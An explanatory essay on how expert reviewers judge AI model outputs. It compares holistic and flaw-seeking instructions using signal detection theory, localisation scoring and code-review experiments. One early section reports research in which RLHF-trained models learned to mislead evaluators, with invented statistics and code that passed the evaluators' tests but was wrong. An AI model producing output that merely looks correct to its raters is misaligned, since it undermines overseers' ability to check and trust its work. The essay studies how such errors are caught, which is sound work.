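# Flaw-Seeking and Holistic Instructions for Expert Reviewers of AI Model Outputs

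## What expert reviewers of model outputs are asked to do

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. Their output is fluent, but a program they write can still crash and a medical answer can still give an unsafe dose. So developers pay people to read and judge the output. Some are ordinary raters, and others are expert reviewers, such as physicists, doctors or programmers, who know the field well enough to check the work and whose verdicts developers often treat as the truth. Developers broadly give these experts one of two instructions, either to judge the output as a whole or to look for mistakes in it.

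### How human judgments train and test a model

The main training method that uses such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because paying people to read every answer produced in training would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

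Human judgments are also used to evaluate models. Developers report how often raters approve a model's answers, and they check automatic graders by how closely they match human verdicts. Both training and evaluation are vulnerable to the kinds of mistakes that raters regularly let through. The reward model learns to let them through too, so training does not discourage them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how badly RLHF can mislead evaluators. They asked people to judge whether outputs from a model before and after RLHF were correct, without telling them which version had produced each one. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each answer. In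 the other task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts. The team ran the question task twice, once with a reward model built for that task and once with a general one trained on public votes on chatbot answers.

| Task | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after RLHF | Rise in approval (points) |
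|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues call the approval of a wrong output a "false positive", which can be confusing because a reviewer looking for flaws would call it a missed flaw.

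The evaluators' shortcuts failed them. Laziness does not seem to explain the result, because they used the full three minutes on the questions whichever model had answered, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and many began by scanning for code likely to break on extreme inputs. After RLHF, the model wrote less of this code and its programs were harder to read, so evaluators fell back on their tests. One wrong program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset. On the questions, the model after RLHF invented statistics that sounded relevant, or kept to one consistent line of argument where the model before RLHF had contradicted itself.

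Researchers have since disputed how far RLHF itself is to blame. In the 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training pipeline had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage, so the model being trained could only learn to sound right. When the three researchers repaired the general-reward version and switched to a newer model that could take in the whole text, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They repaired only that setting and did not rerun the human study. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, that truncation is common in popular training software and that they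 withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters have no time to check long articles.

The critics seem right that the "after" column probably overstates what competent RLHF does. But the evaluators' mistakes count whatever produced the outputs, and the "before" column is already bad. With a few minutes for each output, people approved 30–47% of the wrong ones from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. Separate evidence supports the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language it studied, such as vague hedging and unsupported claims, became substantially more common. On a second benchmark, which tested political neutrality, the rises were smaller, about 4% to 10%.

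More time helps reviewers less than one might hope. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors review short pieces of code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece, but they still caught far fewer of the bugs than AI reviewers (language models that check work) did. The team attributed this mainly to people writing shorter reviews with fewer comments when they worked without AI help, and then to gaps in their knowledge.

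The same team went back to answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", and found that people marked them down much more often when checking a specific criticism than when giving them a second general look. When an AI reviewer claimed to see a problem, people who read the answer alongside that criticism lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second rater rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, the figure was 6%. The two groups of answers differ, since the AI reviewer had picked the suspicious ones, and a confident criticism can also persuade people of faults that aren't there.

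### Why experts re-grade the outputs

Because ordinary raters miss so much, developers use expert re-grading, in which a person with knowledge of the field reviews outputs that raters or an automatic grader have already judged and corrects any wrong verdicts. The resulting verdict is called the reference label, or gold-standard label, and developers treat it as correct when they score other raters and models. Wen and colleagues note that the best measure of correctness usually comes from several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive to use at scale. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, points out that developers validate AI judges against expert annotations, so inconsistency among the experts makes both the judge's score and the labels behind it unreliable.

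In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a model's answers to questions about scholarly work, and several singled out plausible but wrong statements that would have misled a non-expert.

Re-grading can also overturn many of the original marks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited faculty and graduate researchers to audit six physics benchmarks (sets of test questions with reference answers) on which leading models seemed to do poorly. In the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the experts examined 152 cases that the graders had marked wrong. The model had made a genuine error in four. In the other 148, the grader had failed to recognise a right answer, or the question or its reference answer was defective. One model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and got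 no credit because the grader failed to recognise that this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of questions written by specialists, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. On four of the six benchmarks, including this one, the experts reviewed only questions where the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They could therefore find correct answers that the grader had rejected, but not wrong answers that it had accepted. Which outputs reviewers see and what they are told to look for affect the labels before the reviewers make any judgments.

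Experts' labels are not always reliable. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects, including hidden test claims whose correct labels the team already knew. The specialists labeled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims were unsupported, most of them because the team had altered a real sentence to make it false, so at least about half of the specialists' mistakes must have been on flawed claims. The experts did much better when they decided between an existing verdict and a challenge to it, each with its evidence attached. Their accuracy on this task rose over four rounds to 90.9%, but the AI systems that supplied the challenges also improved from round to round, so the gain was not entirely due to the experts.

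Small errors are harder for reviewers to catch than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, including some scores with errors inserted on purpose. They objected to 44% of the flawed scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

### Two instructions for the same job

A holistic instruction asks the reviewer to judge an output's overall quality or correctness and does not mention searching for errors. A flaw-seeking instruction tells the reviewer to search the output for errors and report them. Wen and colleagues used a holistic instruction, asking evaluators only how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that an output was correct. They leave open whether more detailed feedback would have been more reliable.

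Two invented cases show the difference. The first is a 60-line program that calculates a shop's refunds correctly except for orders returned on the last permitted day. The second is a clear, well-organised answer to a parent about a child's ear infection, correct except that it gives the amount of medicine for a whole day as the amount for each of three daily doses.

| | Holistic instruction | Flaw-seeking instruction |
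|---|---|---|
| The refund program | "Read the program and decide how well it does what the task asks. Give one score from 1 to 7 and a sentence of explanation." | "Act as a tester whose job is to break this program. Assume that it contains at least one bug. Check the first and last case of every loop, date and limit. List each bug with its line number and an input that triggers it." |
| The medical answer | "Read the answer and judge how good it is as advice to this parent. Give one score from 1 to 7 and a sentence of explanation." | "Act as a pharmacist auditing a prescription. Assume that the answer contains at least one error that could harm the child. Check every drug, dose and interval against a reference work. Quote each wrong statement and write the correction beside it." |

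Each flaw-seeking version has four sentences, which set, in order, the reviewer's role, what to assume about the work before reading it, what to look for, and what to report. Each can be changed without changing the others. A hospital could ask its pharmacist to check every dose and still want a single score at the end, or it could ask for a list of errors without saying whether there are any. So a finding that "telling reviewers to find flaws" made them stricter is hard to use until one knows which sentence had this effect.

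Instructions in actual use tend to include only some of the four elements. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) had three researchers mark every stretch of text that contained an error and label it as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other. This instruction specifies what to look for and what to report, but it gives the researchers no role to play and at most hints that the text contains errors. *LSR-Ben* (2026) had annotators find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, if there was one, and name its type, which explicitly allowed them to report no error. Ansari and colleagues directed their physicists' suspicion at the test materials, requiring them to consider whether the question and the reference solution were sound before judging the model's answer.

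Leaving a component out of the instructions still affects the review, because reviewers who aren't told what to assume bring their own assumptions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected data that an AI system had already filled in, those with a low opinion of AI left fewer errors uncorrected but also wrongly changed more correct entries. They were still more accurate overall. The following sections cover each of the four components.

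### What each side says for its instruction

People who favour flaw-seeking instructions argue that a reviewer who has to give one score can stop as soon as they form an impression, and that good prose quickly makes that impression favourable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, expect judges to rely more on fluency and their existing beliefs as questions get harder. Telling reviewers to check every dose makes them stop at the one number in the ear-infection answer that they would miss if they skimmed it.

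There is also a logical argument for asking reviewers to look for flaws. A single order with a bad refund shows that the refund program is wrong, but showing that it is right means ruling out every way it could fail. Recchia and colleagues describe this asymmetry as the main hypothesis behind AI debate, a proposal in which two models attack each other's answers in front of a judge. The hypothesis holds better for some work than for other work. For example, no single counterexample shows that a medical summary's emphasis is misleading. Recchia and colleagues also point out that a judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Someone can check for this if the judge lists the errors and their locations, but not if the judge gives only a score.

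Defenders of holistic judgment reply that faults differ in severity. A tripled dose should disqualify a medical answer and ten clumsy sentences should not, but a list of all eleven faults leaves the reader to weigh them. They also worry that reviewers will object for the sake of objecting. A reviewer who has been told there is at least one bug, and who cannot find it, is under some pressure to invent one. McAleese and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in written critiques, where longer ones caught more real bugs but also contained more invented problems and more nitpicks, meaning true but trivial complaints. Contractors comparing critiques in that study answered separate questions about nitpicks and "fake problems" before judging overall quality, and their instructions were to prefer critiques that were accurate and concise as well as comprehensive.

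Careful readers can also produce quite different lists of errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same material, but the overlap between their marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.20 under strict matching and 0.34 under looser matching. Experts may look for errors without being told to. All ten specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* mentioned incorrect answers in their feedback before being prompted, though this doesn't show how many wrong answers they read without flagging.

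## Detection, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

Reviewers told to look for flaws may catch more errors because they object on less evidence, which may also lead them to reject more good work. Or they may catch more because they read more carefully, for example by looking up a dose they would otherwise have skimmed. The detection rate rises in both cases, and signal detection theory is the standard method for telling them apart.

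Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. David Green and John Swets's 1966 book made it well known in psychology, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) reported more than 2,000 references to the book in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The standard textbook now is *Detection Theory*, by Macmillan, Creelman and Hautus. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, such as hearing a tone, and later to lie detectors, juries, X-ray readers and factory inspectors.

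### Four outcomes and two numbers

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy night who thinks a person is approaching. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single strength of evidence, which varies from night to night even when the facts are the same. Similarly, an odd date comparison and an unfamiliar function both add to a reviewer's suspicion of the refund program. Some correct programs look suspicious, and some flawed ones look fine.

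The theory models the reviewer's suspicion as two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one, further to the right, for flawed outputs. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

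"Correct rejection" is an unlucky name here, since the reviewer accepts the output and rejects only the idea that it has a flaw. Hits and misses together make up all the flawed outputs, so the table contains just two independent facts: the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F. From them come the two measures of the theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1.64 for 5%. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance in those units between the curves for correct and flawed outputs. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of output apart. The threshold, c, is the distance from the point where the curves cross to the point where the reviewer starts objecting. A positive c means the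 reviewer wants strong evidence before objecting, and a negative c means the reviewer objects readily. Landy measures c from the centre of the correct outputs' curve, so his values are larger by half of d′ and not directly comparable with values measured from the crossing point.

Neither d′ nor c is a fixed trait of a person. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, which applied both formulas to examiners who sorted tumours into benign and malignant, treats c only as the operating point observed in that group of cases. Difficulty also affects d′. For the experts who checked teaching-video scores in EduPanel, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.7 on two-point errors and 1.4 on four-point errors.

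### One panel, two instructions

Suppose a panel of experts reviews 200 outputs, 40 of them flawed. Under a holistic instruction, the panel catches 16 of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 8 of the 160 correct ones. Under a flaw-seeking instruction, it catches 28 and wrongly rejects 32. For contrast, the last column shows a panel whose judgment has actually improved.

| | Holistic | Flaw-seeking | A real gain |
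|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught, of 40 | 16 (40%) | 28 (70%) | 28 (70%) |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 160 | 8 (5%) | 32 (20%) | 8 (5%) |
| Precision (share of objections that are right) | 67% | 47% | 78% |
| Right verdicts, of 200 | 168 (84%) | 156 (78%) | 180 (90%) |
| Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 35 points | 50 points | 65 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 1.37 | 2.17 |
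| Threshold, c | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The holistic panel had a detection rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so its d′ is z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.253 + 1.645 = 1.392. The flaw-seeking panel had rates of 0.70 and 0.20, so its d′ is 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.366. Detection rose by 30 points, but the ability to tell good work from bad, which d′ measures, barely changed. The flaw-seeking panel objected to 36 more outputs than the holistic panel, and 24 of those were correct.

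Simpler scores give conflicting results about which instruction worked better. The holistic panel had a higher share of correct verdicts, but the flaw-seeking panel scored higher on detection rate minus false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov list both scores, along with the detection rate itself, among the measures that mix up sensitivity and threshold.

Instructions can move a threshold without changing sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a 1976 analysis by Thomas and Hogue, who found that the way a judge defines reasonable doubt for a jury changes how willing the jurors are to convict, but not how well they separate the guilty from the innocent. They also describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold has risen rather than because their sensitivity has fallen. Some measurements of AI reviewers resemble the invented panel.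 But a pharmacist told to check every dose against a reference work can gather more evidence, which a juror cannot do, so instructions to expert reviewers could also change sensitivity. Whether a given instruction moves c, d′ or both in expert review is still an open question that needs to be settled by measurement.

### The curve that a reviewer moves along

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a reviewer's detection rate on the vertical axis against their false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, for each possible threshold. A reviewer who passes everything is at the bottom-left corner, and one who objects to everything is at the top-right. Reviewers who guess fall on the diagonal between them. A reviewer with some skill has a curve that bows above the diagonal towards the top-left corner, where detection is perfect and there are no false alarms.

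Both panels have a d′ of about 1.38. On the curve for that d′, the detection rate is 17% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 40% at 5%, 70% at 20% and 92% at 50%. The flaw-seeking instruction moved the panel up this curve. The panel in the last column is on a higher curve, which it could not have reached by changing its threshold alone.

The area under the curve is the chance that a reviewer who sees one flawed and one correct output side by side will pick out the flawed one. It is about 84% for a d′ of 1.38 and about 94% for a d′ of 2.17. Psychologists often prefer this side-by-side task when they only want to compare sensitivity, because it involves no threshold for objecting, although Landy notes that people can still favour one position over the other.

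Reviewers with the same sensitivity can disagree considerably if their thresholds differ. In 1949 Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that this puzzled the profession until different thresholds were found to be part of the cause. Different thresholds can also make a panel look less sensitive than any of its members. If half the reviewers had a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the other half had rates of 70% and 20%, the pooled rates would be 55% and 12.5%, for a d′ of about 1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people whose sensitivity and thresholds are similar.

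### Where the threshold ought to be

Even if the flaw-seeking instruction only makes the panel more willing to object, it might still be the right one. That depends on how common flaws are and how harmful missed flaws and false alarms are.

Suppose a reviewer reads an output and puts the chance that it is flawed at q. Let M be the loss from a miss and A the loss from a false alarm. Passing the output has an expected loss of q × M, and objecting has an expected loss of (1 − q) × A. Objecting therefore has the lower expected loss when the odds of a flaw, q/(1 − q), exceed A/M. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should object when q is above 10%.

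The reviewer's odds come from two sources. One is the odds before reading, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence of flaws. The other is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more often flawed outputs arouse this degree of suspicion than correct ones do. By Bayes' rule the two multiply. So the reviewer should object when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (1 − p)/p × A/M

On two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio is 1 where the curves cross, and at a distance x to the right of that point it is e to the power d′x. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

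best c = ln β / d′ = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(A/M)] / d′

Landy derives the same rule from a table of the values of the four outcomes, so M and A become the differences in value between being right and being wrong. Because the two logarithms add, rarer flaws raise the threshold and more serious misses lower it, independently of each other. His example is the airport baggage screener, who faces both effects because bombs are very rare and missing one is a catastrophe.

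In the worked example p is 20%, so the first ratio is 4. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best c is about 1.0, at which the panel would catch 38% of the flaws and reject 4.5% of the correct outputs. The holistic panel's c of 0.95 is close to this. A panel with its sensitivity could hardly do better under that assumption, so its 24 misses need not be a sign of carelessness. The flaw-seeking panel's threshold would be best if a miss were about three times as bad as a false alarm.

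For the ear-infection answer, where the flaw triples a child's dose, a ratio of 20 to 1 seems more reasonable, which puts the best c at about −1.2. The panel would then catch 97% of the flawed answers but reject 68% of the correct ones (109 of 160). A review process that rejects so many correct answers is unlikely to last, even though the threshold follows from the ratio. It would be more useful to raise d′ by giving reviewers more time or a reference book.

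The holistic panel makes 24 misses and 8 false alarms, while the flaw-seeking panel makes 12 misses and 32 false alarms. The flaw-seeking instruction avoids 12 misses but adds 24 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. This break-even ratio changes a lot with the prevalence of flaws if the panels' detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

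| Share of outputs that are flawed | Precision, holistic | Precision, flaw-seeking | Flaw-seeking is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 16% | 9.5 false alarms |
| 20% | 67% | 47% | 2 false alarms |
| 50% | 89% | 78% | half a false alarm |

So it makes sense to use reviewers who object more readily when flaws are common, when misses do real damage, or when a false alarm only leads to a second look. They are a poor choice for checking a good model's routine work if each objection overturns a correct verdict. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, fewer than 3% of the rejected answers were really wrong. If the experts there had the hypothetical panel's rates, telling them to hunt for mistakes would have been worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 18 times as much harm as a false alarm.

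Reviewers don't set their thresholds by this formula, but they do respond to how common the target is. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, the share of mismatched IDs shifted people's threshold and had no detectable effect on d′. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* reports a similar result from a task in which a cue was right two times out of three. But Landy notes that people typically show "conservatism", meaning that when odds or payoffs are lopsided, they move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. He adds that they do especially badly when the odds are far from even, which is the usual situation with a strong model. A developer who tells experts that 5% of the outputs are flawed should expect them to adjust their threshold only part of the way.

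### What the formula for d′ assumes

The conclusion that the invented panel gained nothing in discrimination depends on suspicion being normally distributed for both flawed and correct outputs, and on the two distributions being equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov single out equal width as the doubtful assumption. It does look doubtful for model outputs, since flaws range from a wrong digit to a wrong method, and suspicion might well vary more across flawed outputs than across correct ones.

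Suppose the standard deviation of suspicion is 1.5 times as large for flawed outputs as for correct ones. If a holistic panel that catches 40% of flawed outputs and falsely rejects 5% of correct ones relaxed its threshold until it falsely rejected 20%, it would catch only about 61% of flawed outputs. The flaw-seeking panel's 70% would then be a real improvement that the comparison of d′ had missed. If suspicion varied more for correct outputs, d′ would instead make the flaw-seeking panel look too good relative to the holistic one.

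Confidence ratings can show which case holds, but a single pair of rates cannot. If reviewers rate how sure they are that an output is flawed on a scale of 1 to 5, a researcher can count everything from 2 upwards as an objection, then everything from 3 upwards, and so on, and get four points on the ROC curve from one round of review. Plotted as z-scores, the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the correct outputs' distribution divided by that of the flawed ones. d′ requires a slope of 1. In an article on ROC curves from experiments, Swets found straight lines with varying slopes and preferred measures that allow for this variation. The area under a curve fitted to the ratings doesn't require equal widths. Wen and colleagues collected confidence scores of this kind.

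The theory also treats the evidence as fixed while the threshold moves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out where this fails for language models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, was supposed to work like a change of threshold, but it can lead the model to a different answer, so sensitivity changes too. An instruction to an expert may do something similar if it leads her to run more tests. One way to check is to change something that should affect only the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether a text was written by an AI. It added a sentence to the prompt stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, on the reasoning that this should not change sensitivity.

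### Rates near 0% and 100%

The formula fails when a reviewer makes no false alarms or catches every flaw, because z of 0% is minus infinity and z of 100% is plus infinity. This happens easily in small reviews. Two corrections are common. The log-linear rule adds half a case to each of the four cells of the outcome table, even when neither rate is extreme. The 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0% or 100%. For example, it counts zero false alarms among N correct outputs as half a false alarm.

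Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules by simulating observers whose true d′ he knew, 10,000 times for each condition. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true value, and its errors were always underestimates. The 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Both did worse the further an observer's threshold was from neutral, which matters especially for flaw-seeking instructions. In simulations with 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 for observers whose true d′ was 1 and whose false-alarm rate was 95%. An expert who objects to nearly everything can therefore seem worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones when only the threshold has changed.

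For the invented panel, the log-linear rule makes little difference, with d′ values of 1.37 and 1.35. But for a reviewer who catches 16 of 40 flaws and rejects no correct output, the corrected d′ is about 2.5 with 160 correct outputs and about 1.7 with 20, so the estimate depends heavily on sample size. Hautus recommends collecting ratings because they make it rare for every point on the curve to be extreme.

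Sampling error is also large. With 40 flawed and 160 correct outputs, each d′ in the example has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so two panels of this size could differ by 0.5 by chance.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

So far, a reviewer has scored a hit by objecting to a flawed output for any reason. A reviewer who rejects the ear-infection answer for being too long, without noticing the tripled dose, gets full credit. The scoring also ignores how many flaws an output has, so finding one of five counts as much as finding all five.

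The worked example can also be interpreted with threshold models, a rival family that Landy describes. In these models a person either detects the signal or does not, with no degrees of suspicion, and sometimes says yes without detecting it. In the simplest version nobody detects a flaw that isn't there, so every false alarm is a guess. The flaw-seeking panel would then be guessing "flawed" on 20% of the outputs in which it had found nothing. That fits its 28 hits if it found 25 flaws and guessed right on 3 of the other 15. The holistic panel's 16 hits work out at about 15 finds and one correct guess. Under this model, the flaw-seeking instruction raised genuine finds from about 15 to 25, whereas a signal detection analysis of the same counts shows no improvement.

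The threshold model is plausible for a bug that a tester either spots or misses. Graded suspicion seems to better describe someone judging whether a summary has the right emphasis. The threshold model predicts straight-line ROCs and graded suspicion predicts smoothly bowed ones, but checking what the reviewers pointed to is a more direct way to decide between them. If 25 of the 28 objections name the real flaw, the instruction helped, but if only 16 do, the other 12 hits were luck.

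A radiologist can correctly call a scan abnormal but circle the wrong place. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, people saw images of dense breasts for a quarter of a second. When they correctly said that something was there, they marked the right place about 11% of the time. Counting a wider area around the mass as correct raised the figure to 20%, compared with 9% by chance.

Localisation ROC (LROC) is one of two scoring methods that take location into account. The reader gives each image one rating and marks one place, and a hit counts only if the place is right, as *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* sets out. The false-alarm axis is the same as in ordinary ROC. The curve does not have to reach 100%, because a reader who calls every image abnormal will still mark the wrong place in some of them. LROC suits outputs with at most one flaw, or an instruction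 to report the worst one.

In free-response ROC (FROC), the reader marks and rates every suspicious region, with no limit on the number of marks. Chakraborty (2013), in *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis*, explains that a mark counts as correct only if it is close enough to a real lesion. All other marks are false positives. The FROC curve plots the share of all lesions found against the average number of false marks per case, which *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* notes has no upper limit. A reviewer of model outputs who lists ten nitpicks against a correct program therefore commits one false alarm under ordinary scoring and ten under FROC.

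Counting every flaw equally also distorts a reviewer's score, because outputs with many flaws dominate it. If one output has ten flaws and nine others have one each, a reviewer who finds every flaw in the first and none in the rest scores 53% (10 of 19) despite passing nine flawed outputs. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* handles the same problem by weighting lesions so that the weights for each patient add up to one. Weighting the flaws in each output the same way would lower the reviewer's score to 10%. The weights could also reflect severity, which would address part of the argument for holistic judgment.

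Someone still has to decide how closely a reviewer's mark must match a recorded flaw to count. Line numbers are easy to compare, but a reviewer might name the line where the refund program fails while the researcher has recorded the line where the programmer went wrong. The matching rule made a large difference to measured agreement in *Real-World Summarization*. A mark that matches nothing on the list may also be a real flaw that nobody had recorded, in which case the scoring penalises the reviewer for reading carefully.

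## Telling reviewers what to look for: evidence from code review

Code review is a good setting for testing whether an instruction makes reviewers read better or only makes them quicker to object. Developers read and comment on a colleague's proposed change to a program before it goes into use. Researchers can plant a flaw in the change, vary the instructions and count how many reviewers report the flaw. In the main experiments, the researchers wrote the code themselves and most reviewers were working developers who volunteered online, so the results apply to model outputs only by analogy. But the task is close to that of an expert checking a program that a language model wrote.

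### One instruction about security

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review the same 160-line change to a Java program. About 70% of them had at least three years of professional experience. The change let users register for a web service, and it contained two security vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program copied the whole query into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

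The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to one of four groups. They told everyone to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. The first group got no further guidance. The second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The third group got the same text and a checklist of 22 security questions, and was asked to work through every question. The researchers had adapted the checklist from a longer one by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The fourth group got a version with only the seven questions relevant to this change.

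| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The published table has 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%, and the count of 28 fits the study's total of 80 finds for this flaw.

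The instruction greatly improved detection of both flaws, and the effect remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' experience, security knowledge and review time. Neither checklist improved significantly on the instruction alone.

Reviewers given a security instruction were about three times as likely to find a vulnerability as those without one (72% against 24%). Braz and colleagues describe them as eight times more likely, but eight is the odds ratio. Across the three groups with the instruction, 84 reviewers found at least one flaw and 33 found neither, which gives odds of about 2.5. In the group without it, 8 succeeded and 25 did not, which gives odds of 0.32. Dividing 2.5 by 0.32 gives about eight. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare in both groups.

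For the group that got the instruction without a checklist, the plain ratio is 2.9 for the weak scrambling and about 15 for the logged password. The 15 depends on the only person in the uninstructed group who spotted the logged password, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs. If one more person in that group had spotted it, the ratio would have been below 8.

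### Why a sentence made so much difference

When Braz and colleagues asked the uninstructed reviewers why they had missed the logged password, the most common answer was that they had focused on things other than security. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture". Three who missed a flaw said that finding it was not their job.

Developers' accounts of their habits fit this. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, most of whom worked on software where security matters. When asked which issues they focus on in a review, 9 mentioned security, but once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. Braz's group cites an analysis of the Chromium browser project, which found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

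The same thing happens when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe two studies in which 40 computer science students had to build a way to store passwords. None of the students whose task description left out security stored the passwords safely. In the half who were asked for a secure solution, twelve achieved some level of security.

So reviewers who aren't told what to look for rely on their own mental checklists, and for most software developers security seems to be low on that list or missing from it. An expert asked to judge the overall quality of a medical answer probably has a checklist too, and the model's developer won't know whether it includes doses without asking.

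Telling reviewers what to look for helps only those who know enough to recognise it. Reviewers who had the security instruction and still missed the weak hashing did so mainly because they lacked the knowledge. One reviewer with a checklist had noticed MD5 and judged it "a good choice". More than half of the instructed reviewers also missed the logged password, usually because they overlooked it. Specialists would presumably miss fewer flaws through ignorance, but they wouldn't necessarily gain more from the instruction, since some of them would have checked for the flaw anyway.

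### What the experiment cannot show

Every participant reviewed flawed code, so the study has no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate both d′ and the threshold. Braz and colleagues also don't report how many mistaken complaints each group made. The reviewers with the security instruction could have raised twice as many groundless objections as the others, and the published results would look the same. If the team's released data include the reviewers' remarks, someone could count the false complaints per review, but that still wouldn't show how often a security instruction leads people to object to code with no flaws.

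There is some reason to think the gain was real. Reviewers got no credit for just calling the code flawed. Two of the researchers judged whether each reviewer's remarks and checklist answers identified each vulnerability, then compared their judgments with what the reviewer said after seeing the flaws. Reviewers who only became more suspicious would still have had to point to the right lines. However, reviewers who make more complaints are more likely to include the right one.

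The instruction also named and defined a class of flaw that appeared twice in the study. The result is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who are told only to look for errors. The study is closer to a case where a hospital tells a pharmacist to check the doses in a set of answers, some of which contain wrong doses.

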